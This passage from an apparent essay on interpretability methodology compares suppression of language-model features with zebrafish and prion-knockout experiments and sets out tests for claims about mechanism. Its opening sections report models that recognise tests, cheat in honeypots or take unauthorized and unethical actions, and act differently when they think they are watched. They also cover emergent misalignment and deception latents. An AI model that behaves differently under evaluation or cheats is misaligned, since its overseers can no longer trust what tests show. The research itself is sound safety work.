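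In other transcripts, according to the descriptions, the model took the situation to be fake and carried out an unauthorized action anyway. Recognizing a test can also make conduct worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports that Google DeepMind researchers saw Gemini take more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. Suppressing awareness in those scenarios might therefore reduce misconduct. A result from one model and one set of honeypots is a poor guide even to whether suppression would increase or reduce misconduct elsewhere.

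The question has become more pressing as models recognize tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that awareness shaped a concrete choice. But an AI judge assigns the scores from an investigator's review of each transcript, and no edit is made to test whether the model would have chosen differently without that awareness. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

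Changing the prompt can answer part of the question. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot in which Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat, and added a line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This method avoids the main weakness of steering, because a prompt can't push activations to values that no input produces. But it doesn't identify a feature, and the model may have read the line as a hint that cheating would count against it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

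### The toxic persona latent

Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on a narrow set of examples, can change its behavior far beyond those examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers looked for its internal causes in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025).

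In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment", OpenAI researchers compared the activity of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents before and after fine-tuning, then steered models with the latents whose activity had risen most. The latent with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the toxic persona latent. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers less common. The latent's activity without steering could also help predict which fine-tuned models were misaligned.

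This is stronger evidence than Anthropic has for its evaluation-awareness latents, because the toxic persona latent's ordinary activity changes along with the behavior. But the latent doesn't fully explain misalignment, since other latents, including some for sarcasm, also affected it. Part of the improvement may also have come from pushing the latent past zero, toward an opposite character. The results justify concluding that, in the models tested, changing the latent changes misaligned behavior and its activity is a useful warning sign.

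Later work found that the effect extends beyond one fine-tuned model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned Qwen model. Removing that direction also reduced misalignment in versions of the model fine-tuned on different data. A shared direction is easier to explain if the different kinds of training strengthen something the original model already represents.

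*BLOCK-EM* comes closer to the retraining experiment that would correspond to a mutant fish. It penalized models during fine-tuning for strengthening a fixed set of latents that control emergent misalignment, which reduced misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data. But misalignment returned with longer fine-tuning, and the paper reports signs that other features or layers had taken over. The blocked latents were therefore an important route to misalignment, but not the only one a model could learn.

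### Deception latents and reports of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt studied a behavior that can't be checked against known correct answers. They prompted models to attend to their own processing, then asked whether the models had any subjective experience. In Llama 3.3 70B, they steered SAE latents associated with deception and role-play. The model reported experience in 96% of trials with these latents suppressed and in 16% with them amplified.

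If the latents produce deception, suppressing them should make the model more honest, which suggests that its usual denials of consciousness are less honest. To support this reading, Berg and colleagues applied the same edits to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. The model answered more truthfully with the latents suppressed than with them amplified. They do not claim this proves the model is conscious.

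The model reported experience in 96% of trials under suppression and 16% under amplification, but the gap between these figures does not show how much suppression alone changed. If an unedited model reported experience in 90% of trials, suppression would have added only 6 points and amplification would have removed 74. The claim that ordinary denials are dishonest depends much more on the effect of suppression than on the effect of amplification.

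The latents' labels can also mislead. Suppressing a latent labeled as role-play might remove a learned disclaimer, such as "As an AI, I have no feelings", without making the model more honest. A drop in disclaimers can come from a general change in style, as with Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's self-disclaimer latent.

TruthfulQA partly addresses this objection because its questions have known answers, so researchers can tell whether an edit makes the model more accurate. They can't score a model's reports of experience this way, and an edit that discourages popular misconceptions may not have the same effect when the model describes itself.

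A model's honest report about itself can still be wrong, because honesty makes the report match what the model represents as true, which may be mistaken. Training on human writing exposes a model to many first-person descriptions of experience, and it could repeat them without intending to deceive and without any access to the facts about itself.

Anthropic's findings give some support to each side. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5's activations at different points in training and suggested that the later stages may have made the model less inclined to reflect when asked about itself. Training can therefore influence denials, as Berg and colleagues' reading requires. But Anthropic also found transcripts in which Mythos 5.1 gave introspective answers while its activations appeared to represent them as a scripted performance, so training can shape positive reports too.

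The experiment supports the claim that these latents affect Llama's statements about experience after a particular kind of prompt. It is weak evidence that the resulting statements are more honest, and even weaker evidence that they are true.

### Edits as repairs and edits as evidence

A developer who only wants to reduce a behavior may not need these distinctions. Barez and colleagues describe a pragmatic approach to interpretability, which judges safety interventions by how well they perform on measurable proxies for the real goal. They contrast it with an ambitious approach, which aims to explain the mechanism completely.

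There is a good case for the pragmatic approach. OpenAI's researchers found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behavior, and a developer could use this repair without knowing which latents had changed. Doctors have adopted many treatments before anyone knew how they worked. If the cancer drug OTS167 had proved safe and effective in patients, the mistaken belief that it worked through MELK would not have been a reason to withhold it.

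The explanation would still have mattered for predicting which patients would benefit. A doctor who gave OTS167 only to patients with high MELK levels would have selected them by a trait irrelevant to how the drug works. Similarly, a developer who knows only that an edit reduced a behavior on past prompts has little basis for predicting where the edit will fail. More testing can partly make up for this if the tests resemble real use and continue after release.

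Anthropic suppresses evaluation awareness for a different purpose, to estimate how the unedited model would behave if it did not recognize a test. It does not release the edited model. The estimate depends on the assumption that the edit removed this recognition without affecting the model's judgment. If the edit also weakened judgment, the estimate of misbehavior is too high, and if the model still recognized the tests, it is too low. Neither error would matter much if developers used the edit as a repair and measured the results directly.

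A safety argument also has to cover untested situations. A model that behaves well in all 100 honeypots could still misbehave in as many as about 3% of similar situations (at 95% confidence). Real situations may also differ from honeypots in ways that change the rate. Anthropic concludes from the suppression results that developers need more realistic tests.

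## Which further tests would support a claim about mechanism?

When results from zebrafish mutants began to contradict those from morpholinos, geneticists had to decide which suppression results to believe. They settled on several tests that each help rule out a particular mistake, and most of these have a counterpart in feature suppression.

### The morpholino guidelines

In 2017, Stainier and colleagues updated the 2008 guidelines for morpholino experiments because morpholinos could still cause worse defects than mutations did, even in experiments that followed those guidelines. They say the difference may come from off-target damage, compensation, or a mutation that leaves the gene partly working. It may also arise because the mother supplied the egg with normal messenger RNA, which protects a mutant embryo but which a morpholino can block.

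They recommend comparing every morpholino with a mutant. If both cause the same defect, researchers can use the morpholino to study that defect further, but each new defect needs its own comparison. If the results differ, researchers should inject the morpholino into embryos that have no working copy of the gene, the same test that provided evidence of compensation in the *egfl7* mutants.

| Test in zebrafish | Mistake it helps to exclude | Counterpart for a feature |
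|---|---|---|
| Compare with a mutant | Treating damage from the morpholino as the effect of losing the gene | Compare with a model trained without the feature |
| Inject embryos that lack the gene | The same mistake, when mutant and morpholino disagree | Apply the edit where the feature is already inactive |
| Use a second morpholino or another method | Relying on a quirk of one reagent | Suppress a matching latent from another SAE, or use a different edit |
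| Measure a dose-response curve | Blaming the gene for the effects of an excessive dose | Lower the feature in steps within its natural range |
| Rescue with working RNA | Blaming a gene that has nothing to do with the defect | Leave the edit in place and restore the feature later in the run |
| Attempt rescue with RNA that makes no working protein | Crediting the gene when any added RNA would have helped | Restore an unrelated feature of similar size |

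Applying an edit where the feature is inactive is a useful test of steering and projection, but not of zero ablation, which changes nothing there. If subtracting a vector removes hedges from answers in which the hedging latent was at zero, the latent cannot be responsible for their removal. A retrained model is a weaker comparison because it may have learned another way to hedge.

Stainier and colleagues also advise against a once-common control, in which researchers checked that a morpholino could block an artificial gene for a glowing protein. It usually can, but this does not show what the morpholino does to the embryo's own RNA. Checking that a latent is zero after zero ablation has a similar weakness, since it confirms only that the researcher applied the edit.

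A control can mislead if it works only partly. Cunningham and colleagues tested a morpholino against *tbx5a*, a gene that fish need to form fins and a normal heart. They deleted seven bases from the morpholino's binding site, and about half of the embryos in each batch inherited the deletion. At a low dose, 57% of the batch developed normally, as expected if the deletion protected its carriers. At four times that dose, the deletion still protected the heart but not the fins. A separate test showed that the high dose could still partly block the altered RNA, so the fin defects are not clear evidence of off-target damage. Likewise, if a researcher holds a feature at its unedited value in one layer and hedging still falls, the edit may have reached the same feature through another layer or token.

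### A rescue that pointed to the wrong cause

The prion protein, PrP, sits on the surface of nerve cells, and its misfolded form causes fatal brain diseases. *The biological function of the cellular prion protein* (Wulf, Senatore and Aguzzi, 2017) reviews seven lines of mice that lack PrP. The first two, from 1992 and 1994, seemed healthy. Several later lines developed ataxia, a loss of coordination, as cells in the cerebellum died. Researchers initially blamed the loss of PrP. Restoring the PrP gene prevented the ataxia, which would normally count as strong confirmation.

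Later deletions of the PrP gene removed more DNA than earlier ones, including a signal that marks where the cell joins pieces of RNA. Without that signal, the brain made large amounts of Doppel, a related protein from the neighboring gene. Rossi, Cozzio and colleagues (2001) compared mice that all lacked PrP but had different amounts of Doppel, in *Onset of ataxia and Purkinje cell loss in PrP null mice*.

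| Mice without PrP | Doppel in the brain | Ataxia |
|---|---|---|
| Zürich I | Not raised | None |
| One Zürich I and one Zürich II copy | Half the Zürich II level | About 6 months later than in Zürich II |
| Zürich II | High | At about 10 months |
| Zürich II with extra copies of the Doppel gene | Twice the Zürich II level | About 5 months earlier than in Zürich II |

The loss of PrP alone cannot explain these differences, because it was the same in every row. *Doppel-induced cerebellar degeneration in transgenic mice* (2001) describes adding Doppel to the healthy Zürich I mice. The mice became ataxic, and those with more Doppel did so sooner. Adding PrP as well prevented the ataxia, although Doppel levels stayed just as high.

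The rescue was therefore real, but it showed that PrP protects mice from excess Doppel, not that mice need PrP to stay coordinated. Comparing knockouts made in different ways exposed the mistake. Rescue with a broken PrP gene probably would not have, since broken PrP would be unlikely to protect the mice.

The difference in method matters because several knockouts can share a fault. Researchers made most of the early lines from one mouse strain, then bred them into another, which left some of the first strain's DNA beside the deleted gene. Wulf and colleagues report that a variant in this neighboring DNA, not the loss of PrP, explained an apparent defect in how immune cells clear away dead cells. A knockout from 2016 avoids both problems by deleting only eight bases. Those mice develop nerve damage outside the brain as they age, and so do the two healthy-looking early lines. This shared result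 is much better evidence of something PrP normally does.

Restoring a suppressed feature could mislead researchers if the suppression also changed other features. Suppose subtracting a vector lowers a hedging feature and also raises a feature that promotes words like "definitely". Restoring the hedging feature might bring the hedges back only because it outweighs the second feature. To check, a researcher can repeat the suppression while holding the second feature at its unedited value. Undoing the whole edit would not test this, because it would reverse the off-target changes too.

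### Matching claims to causal evidence

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on an equivalent of the morpholino guidelines, but they have proposed several. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal evidence and illustrates them with refusal.

| Level | Question | What the answer supports |
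|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | Researchers can predict refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | Would a particular change have made the model refuse this prompt? | The edit would have worked on this prompt |

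An average drop in hedging after suppression is evidence from an intervention, and it does not show that the feature was necessary for hedging on a particular input. Joshi and colleagues classify necessity as a counterfactual claim because it concerns what would have happened on that input without the feature. Counterfactual claims are a level above interventional ones, and evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level.

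Researchers can rerun a prompt through a language model with one value changed, so the harder problem is deciding what else to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues also emphasize this problem.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that the wording of 53.5% could imply more than the method supported. A typical case is a claim about "the circuit" based on an ablation experiment. The figure is rough. AI models annotated the claims, and when seven of them classified the same claims independently, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. The proposal is also inconsistent about wording, because its annotation rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim while its checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" under association. Joshi and colleagues say the result measures how readers could misinterpret the papers, not whether the findings are wrong.

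It is safest to describe the experiment, as in "Setting this latent to zero reduced hedging on 1,000 factual questions," because readers interpret "this latent controls hedging" in different ways.

### Stating the assumptions

An intervention supports a causal explanation only under certain assumptions, which statisticians call identification assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that authors should list these assumptions. Researchers who use patching, for example, usually assume that the edit does not activate a dormant pathway, that they have found all the relevant components, and that their score captures the behavior.

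Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions elsewhere, but none included what Lin and Liu considered a direct test that could have refuted its assumptions. They chose the papers by hand and one person classified them, so the audit does not show how common the problem is. They also found no such sections in an audit of 30 papers, but this adds little evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic publication details.

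Their proposal asks authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions, with reasons to believe each one.
4. Test each core assumption, or say what result would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill such a section with boilerplate. The fourth requirement protects best against this because it makes authors name a result that would prove them wrong. For example, other researchers can test the statement "If this edit also removes hedges that we explicitly ask for, our explanation is wrong," whereas "We assume no off-target effects" is easy to write and hard to check.

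### Testing in stages

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes five stages in order: state the hypotheses in advance, find candidate features, intervene on them, test them under new conditions, and measure how well they work in practical use. Munigety tried this on GPT-2 small with the name-completion task and found 15 SAE features that each responded strongly to a particular name. Ablation lowered the preference for the matching name by 0.7 logits, but with all 15 ablated, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts.

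Munigety concludes that the features are causal but not necessary. The 98% figure is weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks, because the model preferred the right name by an average of 3.73 logits and could lose much of that preference without changing its answer. The fourth stage, which changed the prompts, was more informative. The features still responded to the right names, but ablating them had much less effect. Checking that a feature is active on new prompts is therefore no substitute for repeating the ablation on them.

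Stating the hypotheses before testing matters because researchers can otherwise keep changing the method until something works. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) calls this a search and does not count its eventual success as evidence. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

### Cost, and whether the tests can ever be enough

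How much work these tests take depends mostly on the claim. Joshi and colleagues accept that interventions take a lot of work, because they require many runs and people to judge the outputs. Munigety's experiments on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. Testing one hedging feature in six ways on 1,000 questions takes only a few thousand answers. Proving that no other route produces a behavior takes far more work, because researchers also have to suppress features in combination.

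A deeper objection is that no finite set of tests can single out one mechanism. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetized, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two explanations of a model may agree on every experiment so far and disagree on one that nobody has tried.

This is true of every science, and it does not make the tests pointless. Each test can rule out specific rival explanations, and a researcher can report which ones remain. Whether those matter depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require finding only the group of directions that carries a concept, while editing a single fact requires separating the individual elements. The objection is strongest against claims to have found the complete mechanism, which is a good reason to make such claims rarely.

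### The hedging feature, tested to the end

All the numbers in this example are invented. Zeroing the latent cut hedging on the 1,000 factual questions from 60% to 10%. So far, this shows only that the edit reduces hedging, not how the model produces it. The model always chooses the most likely token, so its answer to a given question changes only if the researcher makes an edit.

In a natural-value replacement test, the researcher replaces the latent's values in the 600 hedged answers with values from plain answers. Hedging falls to 24%, a drop of 36 points, compared with 50 when the latent was zeroed. The other 14 points depended on pushing the latent below its usual level in plain answers, so they are poor evidence of how the model ordinarily uses it. Copying values from hedged answers into the 400 plain answers adds hedges to only 88 of them. The researcher can say that hedging on these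 questions partly depends on the latent's ordinary values, but that those values are rarely enough to produce it. If zeroing alone had reduced hedging, the researcher could have said only that intervening on the latent can change the behavior.

As a second edit method, the researcher finds a matching latent in a separately trained SAE and replaces its values in the same way. This removes hedges from 330 answers, including 300 of the 360 that changed under the first edit. If the two edits were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of about 198, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of one SAE. The claim is now about whatever the two directions have in common.

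**Joint suppression.** Two other latents are active in many of the answers that still contain hedges. Setting each to its plain-answer value lowers hedging by 4 and 3 points respectively. Changing all three latents together lowers it by 52 points, more than the 43 points expected from adding the separate effects. In logits, however, the joint effect is 4.6 and the separate effects add up to 4.5, so the latents mostly contribute separately. A joint edit of the same size to three unrelated latents lowers hedging by only 2 points. The researcher can no longer claim that the first latent is the only route to hedging, because the other two contribute and 8% of answers still contain a hedge when all three are changed.

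**Off-target effects.** The researcher returns to the first latent and measures other behaviors, using prompts suited to each. The control column shows the average result of edits to unrelated latents that raise perplexity as much as the edit to the first latent does.

| Measure | Unedited | Latent at plain-answer values | Control edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 60% | 24% | 58% |
| Requests for clarification | 30% | 12% | 29% |
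| Refusals of harmful requests | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| Correct answers | 70% | 69% | 69% |
| Answers with "definitely" or similar words | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Hedges when the user asks for one | 98% | 97% | 97% |

*What Would Falsify It?* defines specificity as the effect of the intended edit minus the effect of a matched control. By this measure, the edit lowers hedging by 34 points and requests for clarification by 17. The model can still hedge on request, and its accuracy is almost unchanged, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. "Uncertainty feature" is a better name for the latent than "hedging feature", because it also affects whether the model asks what the user means.

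**Restoration.** Next, the researcher replaces a group of features in an earlier layer with their values from plain answers, and hedging falls to 15%. With that edit still in place, restoring the later latent to its original value on each question raises hedging to 42%, which recovers 27 of the 45 lost points. Restoring an unrelated latent raises it only to 16%. The researcher also confirms that the earlier edit did not strengthen features for confident wording. If it had, the latent might have restored the hedges by outweighing those features, as PrP did with Doppel. These results are good evidence that the latent carries some of the information from the earlier layer that leads the model to hedge.

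Finally, the researcher repeats the natural-value replacement on 500 new factual questions, and hedging falls from 61% to 26%. On 500 medical questions, it falls only from 80% to 73%, although the latent is just as active. The researcher therefore has to exclude medical questions from the claim about the latent's role, because the model may rely on other features there or compensate for the edit.

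The researcher can now claim that, on short factual questions, the model normally uses this feature to turn some of its uncertainty into hedges. This claim goes well beyond what the first experiment supported, but it doesn't explain how earlier layers estimate uncertainty or how later layers determine whether the model hedges or asks for clarification. The table lists what each kind of claim requires.

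| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal handle:** editing the feature changes the behavior | A repeatable change under a stated edit on stated prompts | The change does not recur on similar prompts |
| **Specific handle:** the edit changes this behavior and little else | Small effects on a wide range of other behaviors, and much weaker effects on the target from matched control edits | The edit causes a large change in a behavior that nobody had measured |
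| **Used by the model:** the feature helps produce the behavior in unedited runs | Effects from natural-value replacement, agreement between different edits, and restoration with off-target changes ruled out | The behavior changes only at abnormal values, or an off-target change explains the effect |
| **Sole route:** nothing else can produce the behavior | The behavior disappears on every relevant kind of prompt, and thorough searches find no backup | The behavior survives or returns while the feature stays suppressed |
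| **Full mechanism:** the explanation covers every step from input to output | Correct predictions about new interventions, including ones that separate it from rival explanations | A prediction fails, or a step turns out to work differently in the unedited model |
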